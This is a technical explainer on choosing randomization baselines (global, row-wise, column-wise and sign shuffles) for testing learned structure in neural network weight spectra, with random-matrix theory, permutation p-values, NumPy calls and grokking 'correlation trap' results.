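# Choosing what a weight-shuffling control preserves: global, row-wise, column-wise and sign randomization

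## Singular values, random baselines and shuffled weights

A neural network stores most of what it learns in weight matrices, tables of numbers that turn the activity of one layer into the activity of the next. These numbers are random before training. Training changes them, but nothing in the trained matrix marks which part came from the data and which part is left over from the random start. One way to tell them apart needs only the weights, not any data. Researchers compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. They do the same for a randomized version of the matrix, called the null model or null, and attribute whatever exceeds the null's values to learning. The null shows what the singular values look like when the structure in question is absent.

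Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, modelled a trained weight matrix as noise plus signal and looked for the signal in its spectrum, the full set of singular values. In small or old networks such as LeNet5, they found a random-looking bulk with a few large values outside it. In AlexNet, Inception and nearly every other large network they examined, the spectrum instead had a long tail, with no single cutoff between signal and noise. With such a tail, which singular values count as learned depends heavily on the baseline.

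### Rows and columns

Throughout, a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns maps an input vector x to an output y = Wx, so output i is the sum of W_ij x_j over all inputs j. Each row therefore holds the weights into one output, and each column holds the weights out of one input. *A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields* (Ding, 2026) uses the same convention. A row-wise shuffle permutes the entries within each row, independently for every row, and a column-wise shuffle does the same within each column.

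Some code stores W transposed, which swaps row-wise and column-wise shuffles. PyTorch's standard linear layer stores outputs as rows, matching the convention here, but the GPT-2 implementation in Hugging Face's Transformers library stores inputs as rows. Permuting along the second axis therefore performs a row-wise shuffle on the first and a column-wise shuffle on the second, without raising an error on either. When m and n differ, the shape of the array shows which layout is used. For a square matrix, a safe check is to feed in a vector with a single 1, which returns a stored column if outputs are rows and a stored row if inputs are rows. Papers also vary in their layouts. Ding points out that a published finding about large columns in transformers assumes that each token is a row.

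### What singular values measure

Any real matrix splits into a sum of simple pieces,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the σ's are the singular values, in decreasing order and never negative. The v's are input directions of unit length, all at right angles to one another, and the u's are output directions with the same property. Feed in v₁ and the matrix returns u₁, stretched by σ₁. No other unit input comes out longer. Each piece has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

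The squared singular values of a matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries. Two matrices whose entries have the same magnitudes therefore have the same total, but it can be divided very differently among their singular values. For example, a 2 by 2 matrix of ones has identical rows, and its singular values are 2 and 0. Changing the sign of the bottom-right entry makes the rows orthogonal, and both singular values become √2, about 1.41. The squares add up to 4 in both cases, but in the first matrix the alignment between the rows concentrates the whole total in one direction. In this literature, "learned structure" usually means alignment of this kind among thousands of rows or columns.

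### The spectrum of pure noise

Large random matrices have predictable singular values. Suppose the mn entries are independent draws with mean zero and the same variance s². As the matrix grows with its proportions fixed, the histogram of singular values settles onto a fixed curve, which Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur derived in 1967. The curve lives between a lower limit σ₋ = s|√m − √n| and an upper limit σ₊ = s(√m + √n), and its height at σ is

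√((σ₊² − σ²)(σ² − σ₋²)) / (π s² k σ), with k the smaller of m and n.

The upper limit is the bulk edge. For m = n = 1000 and s = 1, it is 31.6 + 31.6, or about 63.2, and the lower limit is zero. A 4000 by 1000 matrix with the same entry variance has singular values between 31.6 and 94.9, so a larger top singular value can result from matrix size alone.

Many papers state the law for the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, where N is the longer side of the matrix and M the shorter. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) gives the upper edge of these eigenvalues as s²(1 + √(M/N))². Multiplying by N and taking the square root recovers s(√m + √n).

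At finite size, the largest singular value of a random matrix varies slightly around the edge. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) gives the fluctuations of the largest eigenvalue as on the order of M^(−2/3). For the 1000 by 1000 example, this means the largest singular value varies by about a quarter of a unit between random draws, so a value of 65 is well outside the range expected from noise.

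Trained matrices can stay close to this curve. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, trained an image classifier with three hidden layers of 512 units and examined the 512 by 512 weight matrix between the first and second. After training, most of its singular values still followed a Marchenko-Pastur curve with parameters similar to those at the start, while a few larger ones had moved past the upper edge. For most singular values, the components of the associated singular vectors were statistically indistinguishable from Gaussian noise, and only the vectors for the largest values deviated. However, no theory supplies the noise level of a matrix after training, so Thamm and colleagues had to fit the curve's variance and upper edge to the trained spectrum, which means the baseline partly depends on the structure it is supposed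 to detect.

### When a signal becomes visible

Now add one learned piece to the noise: a rank-one matrix θuvᵀ, with u and v of unit length and θ its strength. It might seem that any such addition would raise the largest singular value a little. It does not. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that there is a sharp threshold. In the units used here, with s = 1, the largest singular value of a large matrix stays at the bulk edge until θ passes (mn)^(1/4). Above that it moves to

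√((θ² + m)(θ² + n)) / θ.

For m = n = 1000, the threshold is about 31.6 and the formula simplifies to θ + 1000/θ. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also derived the overlap between the top output direction of the combined matrix and the true u. The last column below gives the square of that overlap, where 1 means perfect recovery.

| Strength θ | Share of the summed squared entries | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with u |
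|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.09% | 63.2 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.16% | 65.0 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.25% | 70.0 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 110.0 | 0.90 |

The method can detect signals too small to find by inspecting individual weights. At θ = 50, the signal contributes about 0.05 to a typical entry, against noise of size 1, yet it produces a spike, a singular value clearly above the bulk edge. At θ = 30, the same kind of signal is not visible in the largest singular value, so a matrix without spikes may still contain learned structure, perhaps spread thinly over many directions. The theorem also assumes that the signal's directions are independent of the noise. Training starts from the noise and builds on it, so for real networks the threshold is only a rough guide to how large a signal must be to produce a spike.

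### Testing against shuffled copies

The formula assumes independent entries with one known variance, which a trained matrix may not have. Its entries are not Gaussian either. Martin and Hinrichs report that a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, almost always fits them well. That alone would matter little, since, as *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) notes, the Marchenko-Pastur law covers large matrices of independent entries whenever their variance is finite. Problems arise when a matrix of limited size has a few enormous weights, or when the average weight has drifted away from zero. Shuffling accounts for both because the shuffled copy contains the same values in different positions.

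Researchers use the shuffled copy in two ways. Prakash and Martin shuffle all the entries so that the theory applies more accurately, then fit a Marchenko-Pastur curve to the shuffled spectrum. Martin and Hinrichs also compare the original and shuffled spectra directly by measuring the distance between their histograms. In a layer of the image classifier VGG16 that they used as an example of good training, the original spectrum had a long tail, while the shuffled spectrum was a compact bulk.

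A randomization test turns such a comparison into a probability. Choose a statistic before looking, say the largest singular value. Compute it for the trained matrix, make K randomized copies, and compute it for each. If b of the copies score at least as high as the original, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (K + 1).

With 99 copies, none of which reaches the trained value, p is 0.01. The 1 is added because the original counts as one of the K + 1 matrices and, under the null hypothesis, is equally likely to have any rank among them. Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that the more intuitive b/K can give p-values of exactly zero. In their genetics example, if 30,000 genes with no effect are each tested with 1,000 permutations, about 30 will get a p-value of zero, which no correction for multiple testing can remove.

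The same arithmetic applies to weight analyses. A transformer with 32 layers and seven matrices in each gives 224 tests. The simplest way to keep the chance of even one false alarm under 5% is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests, so a matrix counts as significant only if its p-value is about 0.00022 or less. Reaching a p-value that low takes at least 4,479 shuffled copies per matrix, each with its own singular value computation. Most comparisons use far fewer copies and report a gap between spectra without a p-value, which is reasonable when the gap is large but is not a significance test.

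*More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) defines the exact p-value as the fraction of all possible shuffles that score at least as high as the original. A million entries have far too many orderings to try, so the test uses K random ones instead. Hemerik and Goeman (2014) showed in *Exact testing with random permutations* that this is valid under two conditions. First, the null hypothesis must make the original and its randomized copies equally likely. Second, the allowed randomizations must form a group, meaning that the set includes doing nothing, each randomization has an inverse in the set, and applying any two in succession is equivalent to applying one in the set. Under these conditions, a test at level α gives a false positive with probability at most α. The probability is exactly α if there are no ties among the statistics and α is a multiple of 1/(K + 1), which is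 why people pick 19, 99 or 999 copies.

Permuting all entries, permuting within rows, permuting within columns and flipping signs at random all satisfy the group condition, so the mathematics of the test gives no reason to prefer one scheme to another. The schemes differ in the hypothesis they test. A global shuffle, which applies one random permutation to all mn entries, tests the hypothesis that every arrangement of these entries was equally likely. Aligned rows violate that hypothesis, but so does a single row of unusually large weights that are otherwise pure noise, and a tiny p-value does not distinguish between the two.

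### Why transformers make the choice matter

We should expect a transformer's weight matrices to have unequal rows and columns. Each token has a long vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. Each coordinate therefore persists through the whole depth of the model, and many matrices share it.

The read matrices take their input from the residual stream, so their columns correspond to residual coordinates. They include the query, key and value matrices of the attention mechanism and the first matrices of each feed-forward block. The write matrices add their output to the stream, so their rows correspond to residual coordinates. An unusual coordinate may therefore stand out in the columns of the read matrices and the rows of the write matrices.

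A normalization layer usually sits between the residual stream and a read matrix. It rescales the whole vector to a standard size, then multiplies each coordinate, or channel, by its own learned number, called the gain. The matching column of the read matrix multiplies the same coordinate, so part of the column's effective scale may be stored in the gain.

The null has to fit the question. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how strongly a writer's output overlaps with the directions to which a reader responds, and compares this with the overlap after a random rotation of either side. Under such rotations, the squared overlap averages exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. This null is sensible for a question about direction but would be useless here, because a rotation leaves every singular value unchanged.

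A global shuffle is a problematic baseline for singular values because it erases differences in scale between rows and columns. Ding trained language models with 70 million parameters from Gaussian, Laplace and uniform starting weights, then rescaled the trained matrices until all rows and columns had the same root-mean-square size. The magnitudes of the rescaled entries matched those of a Gaussian to within 0.26%, up to the 99th percentile. Much of what looks non-Gaussian in the pooled entries thus comes from mixing rows and columns of different scale.

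Suppose a 1000 by 1000 matrix holds independent noise with standard deviation 1, except in one column where the noise is ten times larger. That column has length about 316, so the largest singular value is at least about 316. After a global shuffle of the same entries, the bulk edge is about 66. Compared with that shuffle, the original matrix has a large spike, even though no two of its columns are aligned beyond chance. Training may well have made that column large, and the network may depend on it. Choosing a null therefore involves deciding whether to preserve differences in scale between rows or columns.

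## What each randomization keeps and what it destroys

Each of the four schemes takes an m by n matrix W and returns a randomized copy of the same size. A global shuffle can move an entry anywhere in the matrix, a row-wise shuffle can move it only within its row, and a column-wise shuffle can move it only within its column. Sign randomization leaves every entry in place and flips the sign of each independently with probability 1/2.

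A 2 by 2 example shows how much the choice of randomization can matter. *EinSort* (Koike-Akino, Liu and Wang, 2026) considers the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose singular values are 3 and 1. Swapping the two entries of the second row makes the rows identical and changes the singular values to √10, about 3.16, and 0. The matrix is small enough to list every copy that each scheme can produce. Under a row-wise or column-wise shuffle, the largest singular value is 3 half the time and 3.16 the other half. Under a global shuffle, it is 3 a third of the time and 3.16 otherwise. Under sign randomization, it is 3 half the time and √5, about 2.24, the other half. The original value of 3 is thus the smallest possible under all three shuffles and the largest possible under sign randomization. This happens because all four entries are positive, and shuffling preserves their average of 1.5 while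 randomizing their signs does not.

The order of entries within rows also affects the spectrum in real models. Koike-Akino and colleagues took a value matrix from the small language model Qwen3-0.6B and sorted each row from its lowest entry to its highest. Low-rank approximations of the sorted matrix had less than a tenth of the error of those of the original. A row-wise shuffle could in principle produce the sorted matrix, though it never will in practice. Rows with the same contents can therefore have very different spectra depending on the order of their entries, and a row-wise shuffle shows which spectrum to expect when that order is random.

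### What stays fixed

The table lists what each scheme preserves exactly. A row's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which equals the row scale times √n. Column norms are calculated the same way.

| Quantity | Global shuffle | Row-wise shuffle | Column-wise shuffle | Sign randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry marginal | kept | kept | kept | magnitudes only |
| Size of the largest entry | kept | kept | kept | kept |
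| Grand mean | kept | kept | kept | lost |
| Row means | lost | kept | lost | lost |
| Column means | lost | lost | kept | lost |
| Row norms | lost | kept | lost | kept |
| Column norms | lost | lost | kept | kept |
| Position of each magnitude | lost | lost | lost | kept |

A quantity is "lost" if it varies across randomized copies around a typical value that does not reflect the original arrangement. For example, after a global shuffle of a 1000 by 1000 matrix with roughly Gaussian entries, the row norms typically differ from one another by about 2%, however unequal they were before.

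A scheme cannot test a quantity it preserves. If the statistic is the largest row norm, every row-wise copy ties with the original, and the p-value is 1 for any matrix. Singular values are a useful statistic because none of the four schemes fixes them completely. All four fix the sum of their squares, so the original and its copies are already on the same scale.

Rescaling shuffled weights can confound their comparison with the originals. *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues, 2026) compares a recurrent network built from the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* with shuffled versions, listing what each shuffle preserved. The weight shuffles kept the connections and the pool of signed weights but changed the spectral radius, the largest magnitude among the matrix's eigenvalues. The researchers then rescaled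 every network to a common spectral radius, so the shuffled networks also differed from the original in overall weight size. They note that their design cannot separate the effect of this difference from that of the shuffling itself. Dividing each weight spectrum by its own largest singular value before comparing it with a null would cause a similar problem.

Several of the preserved quantities put a lower bound on the largest singular value. That value is the maximum of uᵀWv over unit vectors u and v, so any choice of u and v gives a lower bound. If u and v each contain a single 1, the bound is the absolute value of one entry. If u picks out a row and v points along it, the bound is that row's norm, and the same holds for columns. If u and v are constant vectors, the bound is the absolute value of the grand mean times √(mn).

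A scheme that preserves one of these quantities also preserves the lower bound that quantity places on the largest singular value. In every row-wise shuffled copy, the largest singular value is at least the largest row norm of the original. In a sign-randomized copy, it is at least as large as both the largest row norm and the largest column norm. A global shuffle preserves only the bounds set by the largest entry and the grand mean, so a matrix with one oversized column can have a much larger top singular value than its globally shuffled copy.

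### The average randomized copy

We can also compare the schemes by averaging over all the copies that each can produce. We write g for the grand mean, r for the vector of row means and c for the vector of column means.

| Scheme | Average copy | Singular value of the average copy | Average squared entry at row i, column j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shuffle | g in every position | size of g × √(mn) | mean square of the whole matrix |
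| Row-wise shuffle | r times a row of ones: row i holds its own mean throughout | length of r × √n | mean square of row i |
| Column-wise shuffle | a column of ones times c: column j holds its own mean throughout | length of c × √m | mean square of column j |
| Sign randomization | zero in every position | 0 | the original squared entry |

The average copy has rank one or zero. Each copy equals this average plus fluctuations that average out to zero, and the table's last column shows how large the entries are at each position. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2026) derives the column-wise entry for data matrices, showing that shuffling within columns gives every position in a column the average variance of that column. Row-wise shuffling does the same for rows, global shuffling gives every position in the matrix the same variance,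 and sign randomization does not average variances across positions.

If the average copy is large enough, the shuffled matrices have a spike of their own. For an m by n matrix whose entries have standard deviation 1 and grand mean g, the average copy under a global shuffle has strength g√(mn). By the visibility threshold of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, it produces a spike once that strength exceeds (mn)^(1/4). The grand mean therefore only has to exceed (mn)^(−1/4), which is about 0.032 for a 1000 by 1000 matrix and 0.016 for a 4096 by 4096 one. In the larger matrix, a shift of under 2% of the typical entry size can put a spike in the trained spectrum and in every shuffled copy, though it would be very hard to notice in a histogram of the weights.

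Row means need a different threshold because noise alone makes them nonzero. In 1000 by 1000 unit-variance noise, each row mean is typically around 0.032 in size, and the average row-wise copy has a singular value of about 31.6, which causes no spike. To produce a spike, a real pattern in the row means has to contribute more than another 31.6. Because the squares of the two contributions add, this happens once the singular value of the average copy passes about 44.7. Computing g, r and c before shuffling takes a single pass through the matrix and shows whether the null will contain a spike that has nothing to do with noise.

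The fluctuations around the average are very weakly dependent, because an entry that a shuffle puts in one position is no longer available for another. *The smallest singular value of random combinatorial matrices* (2020) notes that shuffling a fixed matrix makes its entries, rows and columns all dependent. Two entries of a globally shuffled m by n matrix have a correlation of −1/(mn − 1), or about minus one in a million for a 1000 by 1000 matrix. Two entries in the same row of a row-wise shuffled matrix have a correlation of −1/(n − 1).

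Adamczak, Chafaï and Wolff (2014) proved in *Circular law for random matrices with exchangeable entries* that such tiny correlations do not add up enough to change the overall distribution of eigenvalues in a large matrix. As the matrix grows, its suitably scaled eigenvalues fill a disc uniformly, as they do for independent entries. Their theorem does not cover singular values, but Hong and colleagues prove a matching result for the singular values of noise after column-wise shuffling. The formulas for independent noise are therefore a good guide to shuffled copies, although neither result alone is enough to locate the largest singular value.

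### What each scheme assumes

*Consistency of invariance-based randomization tests* (Dobriban, 2021) puts permutations, sign changes and rotations into one framework, in which the null hypothesis is always that the chosen transformations do not change the distribution of the data.

The hypothesis for the global shuffle is that the entries are exchangeable, meaning that every rearrangement has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and they remain so if the same random shift is added to all of them, although they are then no longer independent. The row-wise hypothesis requires entries to be exchangeable only within each row, so rows may differ in mean, scale or distribution shape. The column-wise hypothesis lets columns differ in the same ways.

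Every row-wise or column-wise shuffle is also a global shuffle. A matrix that satisfies the global hypothesis therefore also satisfies the row-wise and column-wise hypotheses, but not vice versa. Rejecting either of these weaker hypotheses is more informative than rejecting the global one. If the row-wise hypothesis is false, differences between the rows' distributions cannot be the whole explanation, whereas rejecting the global hypothesis leaves that possibility open.

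Shuffling within rows and then within columns preserves neither row scale nor column scale, so keeping both requires a different kind of randomization. The row-wise step spreads the entries of a large column over all the columns, and the column-wise step then spreads the entries of a large row over all the rows. Alternating the two steps many times amounts to a global shuffle, because any two entries can trade places through swaps within single rows and columns. For example, the entries at row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 2 can be exchanged by swapping the first two entries of row 1, then the first two entries of column 2, then the first two entries of row 1 again. A distribution that is exchangeable within rows and within columns must therefore be exchangeable globally.

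Sign randomization instead assumes, as Hong and colleagues state it, that the noise has independent entries, each symmetric around zero, with variances that may differ. Strictly, the test only needs every pattern of signs to be equally likely given the magnitudes. The magnitudes can therefore have any structure, including large rows, large columns or blocks, and learned structure that lies only in the magnitudes is part of the null.

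Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, compare the two kinds of assumption for brain-imaging data. Exchangeability requires identical distributions but not symmetry. Independent symmetric errors require symmetry but not identical distributions. Neither implies the other, as simple matrices show:

- Independent draws from an exponential distribution are exchangeable, but they are all positive, so they are not symmetric around zero.
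- Independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and a different variance at every position are symmetric but not exchangeable, even within rows or columns.

Winkler and colleagues note that permutations and sign flips can be combined if both assumptions hold, and that this is mainly useful when a small sample allows few rearrangements. Weight matrices have plenty of rearrangements, so combining the two methods would only discard more information. A newly initialized matrix of independent, mean-zero Gaussian entries with a common variance satisfies all four hypotheses, but training can violate them one at a time.

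### Randomizations that change nothing

Randomly reordering whole rows or columns of W, or randomly flipping the sign of entire rows or columns, leaves every singular value unchanged. Each operation multiplies W from the left or right by a permutation matrix or a diagonal matrix of plus and minus ones. These matrices are orthogonal, so they only rotate or reflect the singular vectors (Winkler et al.).

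*Multi-level block permutation* distinguishes rearranging whole blocks of observations from shuffling observations within a block. Moving whole blocks is a legitimate method in other fields, such as imaging, where the test statistic changes because it depends on which observation goes with which experimental condition. Singular values do not depend on the order of the rows, so only shuffling within rows or columns changes them.

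The two operations look almost identical in code. NumPy calls them `permutation` and `permuted`, and both methods accept an axis. NumPy's *Random Generator* page illustrates them on a 3 by 5 array that holds the numbers 0 to 14. With `axis=1`, `permutation` moves whole columns, so every row is reordered in the same way. The first row becomes 1, 3, 2, 0, 4 and the second becomes 6, 8, 7, 5, 9. With the same axis, `permuted` shuffles each row independently, and the first two rows become 1, 0, 2, 4, 3 and 5, 7, 6, 9, 8. The original array and the output of `permutation` both have rank two, while the output of `permuted` has rank three.

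For a matrix stored with outputs as rows, and with `rng` standing for a NumPy random generator, these calls carry out the four schemes:

| Scheme | Call |
|---|---|
| Global shuffle | `rng.permuted(W)` |
| Row-wise shuffle | `rng.permuted(W, axis=1)` |
| Column-wise shuffle | `rng.permuted(W, axis=0)` |
| Sign randomization | `W * rng.choice([-1, 1], size=W.shape)` |

The first call works because NumPy flattens the array when the caller gives no axis. `rng.permutation(W)` does not flatten it and by default moves whole rows, so an intended global shuffle leaves the spectrum unchanged. The older function `np.random.permutation` also shuffles a multidimensional array only along its first index. *New random.Generator method* (Weckesser, 2020) announced `permuted` in August 2020, so older analysis code is worth checking. JAX uses a single `permutation` function for both purposes, and it moves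 whole rows or columns unless the caller sets `independent=True`. The corresponding mistake in sign randomization is to draw one sign per row instead of one per entry.

The mistake can lead a researcher to conclude that the matrix contains no structure, whatever is in it. In exact arithmetic, every copy would tie with the original and the p-value would be 1. On a computer, rounding errors in the last digits break the ties, and the p-value can land anywhere between 1/(K + 1) and 1. Null singular values that agree with the trained ones to six or more digits reveal the mistake. Running the code on a matrix with a known answer, such as noise in which one column is five times too large, can also reveal it.

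### Six planted structures

That matrix is the first of six test cases. Each starts from a 1000 by 1000 matrix of independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, which has a bulk edge of 63.2.

- Large column: multiply one column by 5.
- Large row: multiply one row by 5.
- Balanced rank-one signal: add 0.158 or −0.158 to every entry, in a rank-one pattern with equally many plus and minus signs in every row and column. Its strength θ is 158.
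- Row means: add 0.158 to every entry in half of the rows and subtract it from every entry in the other half. The strength is again 158.
- Grand mean: add 0.158 to every entry, also with a strength of 158.
- Single entry: set one entry to 158.

The table gives the largest singular value of each original matrix and of its randomized copies. All the figures are large-matrix approximations.

| Planted structure | Original | Global shuffle | Row-wise shuffle | Column-wise shuffle | Sign randomization |
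|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large column | 161 | 64 | 64 | 161 | 161 |
| Large row | 161 | 64 | 161 | 64 | 161 |
| Balanced rank-one signal | 164 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Row means | 164 | 64 | 164 | 64 | 64 |
| Grand mean | 164 | 164 | 164 | 164 | 64 |
| Single entry | 164 | 164 | 164 | 164 | 164 |

For the large column, the original value follows from adding squared lengths. The column's squared length is about 25 × 1000 = 25,000. Each of the other 999 columns has a component of typical size 1 in the same direction, and together these add roughly another 1,000. The largest singular value is therefore at least √26,000, or about 161. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2004) gives the exact limit. For a square N by N matrix in which one row or column has α times the variance of the rest, the squared largest singular value approaches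 N(α + α/(α − 1)). With α = 25 this is 26,042, whose square root is also about 161.

The other four originals are each noise plus a rank-one matrix of strength θ = 158. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's formula gives θ + 1000/θ ≈ 164. It applies even to the single entry, because their result for Gaussian noise holds for any fixed low-rank addition, however concentrated.

Most of the null values need no further calculation. If the planted matrix satisfies a scheme's hypothesis, its randomized copies have the same distribution as the original and therefore the same largest singular value. Shuffling within columns or randomizing signs leaves the large column as a column of noise five times too large. The matrix with planted row means has exchangeable entries within each row, so the row-wise null reproduces its value of 164. A constant shift satisfies all three permutation hypotheses. A single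 huge entry gives the same largest singular value whatever its position or sign.

In every other case, the randomization breaks up the structure and leaves what is effectively noise with a slightly higher variance. The planted structures raise the sum of squared entries by 2.4% or 2.5%, and all four schemes preserve that sum, so the bulk edge rises from 63.2 to about 64.0.

The approximations work well for matrices of this size. Baik and Silverstein simulated a 1000 by 2000 matrix with two enlarged variances, for which their theory predicts leading eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67. The simulations gave 3.78 and 4.59 with Gaussian entries, and 3.76 and 4.67 with entries of plus or minus 1. The largest error is under 2%, and taking square roots to get singular values roughly halves it.

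The first two rows of the table show which nulls give the false alarm that an oversized column caused in the earlier example. All the entries are independent, yet two of the four nulls put the original far above the noise, at 161 against 64. The global and row-wise nulls do this for the large column, and the global and column-wise nulls do it for the large row.

A difference much smaller than a factor of 5 is enough to create a spike. In a square matrix, Baik and Silverstein's formula puts the threshold at twice the variance, so a column creates a spike once its scale exceeds 1.41 times that of the others. In a matrix with four times as many rows as columns, the threshold factor is only 1.22 for a column but 1.73 for a row.

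The planted row means show the opposite problem. The rows are aligned because each contains the same constant vector with a plus or minus sign, so the matrix converts the sum of its inputs into one particular pattern of outputs. This is a spectral correlation, because all the rows and columns have nearly the same scale. But a row-wise shuffle preserves each row's mean as well as its scale, so a comparison with the row-wise null doesn't detect the correlation. The column-wise shuffle misses column means for the same reason, and all three permutations miss a grand mean, which only sign randomization removes.

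Sign randomization cannot break up structure concentrated in one row, one column or one entry. Hong and colleagues therefore assume that each signal is spread out when they prove that their sign-based method finds the right number of signals. They measure concentration by dividing a singular vector's largest component by the vector's length. The ratio is 1 if the vector has a single nonzero component and 1/√n if it is spread evenly over n components. Both the left and right singular vectors have a ratio of about 0.03 for the balanced signal in the table and 1 for the single entry.

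Each of the six structures gives a different pattern of results across the four nulls. A value that exceeds only the sign null suggests a shifted mean, while one that exceeds all four suggests a signal spread over many entries with mixed signs. Trained matrices are likely to contain several structures at once, which makes the pattern harder to read. If one column and one row are both too large, the original has two large singular values, but column-wise copies have only one because the shuffle scatters the large row. Hong and colleagues describe two ways to compare singular values with the null. Comparing each with the null's value of the same rank would show the original's second value as an excess, while comparing all of them with the null's largest could miss it. They suggest the latter, more conservative option when finding too many signals is the main worry.

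Under any of the schemes, a strong signal can also hide a weaker one, because randomization turns the strong signal into extra noise. Dobriban identifies this interference as a disadvantage of randomization tests compared with a test whose threshold comes from the noise alone. In the table, the extra noise raises the edge only from 63.2 to 64.0. But if the balanced signal had strength 1000, its sum of squares would equal that of the noise, and the edge would be about 89 in all four nulls. A second, independent signal of strength 64.5 would then produce a singular value of about 80, which is well above the true noise edge but below the edge of every null.

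## Global shuffling and the outliers that survive it

A global shuffle preserves less than a row-wise or column-wise shuffle, but researchers use it more than any other scheme on neural network weights. It works well for testing whether an unusual spectrum comes from the values in a matrix or from their positions.

### Heavy-tailed entries and heavy-tailed spectra

A matrix with enough very large entries has large singular values even if nothing in it is aligned. Martin and Mahoney consider independent entries with a power-law tail, where the probability that an entry exceeds x in size falls off as x^(−μ), so a smaller μ means more extreme entries. Above μ = 4, the spectrum of a large matrix has the usual bulk edge. Between 2 and 4, the variance of the entries is finite, but the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW/N grows with the size of the matrix, roughly as M^(4/μ − 1). Below 2, the variance is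 infinite and the spectrum follows a power law.

In a 1000 by 1000 matrix scaled to unit variance, a single entry produces a spike once it exceeds about 31.6. With a tail exponent of μ = 5, the largest of the million entries is typically around 12, too small to produce one. With μ = 3, it is around 58, which gives a singular value of about 75, above the bulk edge of 63.2. For the Laplace distribution, which fits most trained layers, the largest entry is only about 10. A clearly non-Gaussian pool of weights can therefore still produce an ordinary bulk when shuffled.

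Martin and Mahoney matched the spectra of two AlexNet layers to random matrices with μ of about 2 and 2.5. They stress that the weights themselves need not have such heavy tails, because strong correlations can produce the same kind of spectrum. A global shuffle can distinguish the two explanations. If the long tail survives, the entry values are enough to explain it. If the spectrum collapses to a compact bulk, as it did in the VGG16 layer described earlier, the tail came from the arrangement of the weights. Martin and Hinrichs remark that heavy-tailed entries would be the easiest way to get a heavy-tailed spectrum, but they do not observe this in practice.

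### How WeightWatcher counts traps

WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that Charles Martin develops, also uses the global shuffle for a different purpose. It checks whether the shuffled copy itself looks like noise. Prakash and Martin describe the procedure in five steps:

1. Take one layer's weight matrix from a saved checkpoint.
2. Randomly permute all its entries.
3. Compute the singular values of the shuffled matrix and convert them to eigenvalues by squaring them and dividing by the longer side.
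4. Fit a Marchenko-Pastur curve to the bulk of these eigenvalues, which gives a noise level and an upper edge.
5. Count the eigenvalues that exceed this edge by more than the Tracy-Widom scale, the typical random fluctuation of the largest eigenvalue of pure noise.

Prakash and Martin call each such eigenvalue a Correlation Trap. The name refers to a suggestion by Martin and Hinrichs that whatever causes the outlier may "trap" the useful correlations in the unshuffled matrix and keep them from forming a smooth heavy tail. In their example of a layer with a trap, the original spectrum looked much like the shuffled one, apart from a small shelf at the upper end.

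### Traps in networks that train for too long

The main evidence comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs poorly on new data until much later, when its test accuracy suddenly rises. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, continued training well past this rise. Test accuracy eventually fell while training accuracy stayed perfect, a phase they call anti-grokking.

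Their first network had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify handwritten digits from 1,000 MNIST images, 100 per digit. It trained for up to 10 million steps. The main runs did not use weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and later fell to about 50%. The table shows results for the shuffled first layer. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the observed eigenvalues and the fitted curve.

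| Stage | Steps | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | p-value | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before generalization | about 100,000 | 0.012 | about 1 | 0 |
| Peak test accuracy | 1 million | 0.021 | about 1 | 0 |
| After the collapse | 10 million | 0.304 | 0.000019 | 9 |

The traps account for only part of the misfit in the last row. Nine outliers among this layer's 200 eigenvalues could produce a gap of only about 0.045, so the rest of the spectrum must also depart from the fitted curve. The exact p-value deserves little weight, because Prakash and Martin give two noise levels for this fit, about 0.95 and about 2, and elsewhere report the same p-value for the second layer.

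In the second task, a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113. Its average test accuracy was 97% in the good phase and 68% in the late phase. None of its eight weight matrices had a trap in the earlier phases, but each had three to seven in the late phase, with an average of 4.88. Prakash and Martin later added an eight-layer GPT-2-style model that had to combine pairs of invented facts to answer new questions. Traps also appeared in this model as its test accuracy declined.

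The trap count marks a decline in test accuracy more than it predicts one. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* reports that traps appeared in the MNIST run as soon as test accuracy began to drop. They still appeared before WeightWatcher's other warning sign, a very heavy tail in the unshuffled spectrum. Martin and Hinrichs also induced a trap in a small network by raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch size, and performance got worse. But Martin co-wrote all of these studies, so the evidence comes from one group of collaborators.

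### Controls and the replacement test

Prakash and Martin checked whether traps merely reflect larger weights overall. They changed the overall weight scale of the MNIST network and again found no traps in the first two phases and an average of 4.56 per layer in the last. However, the total weight norm also rose in the last phase, from about 17 to 28, so this comparison does not separate traps from larger overall weights well. A more convincing argument is that multiplying a whole matrix by a constant multiplies its outliers and its bulk edge by the same factor, so the trap count cannot change. The count depends on how large a few weights are relative to the others.

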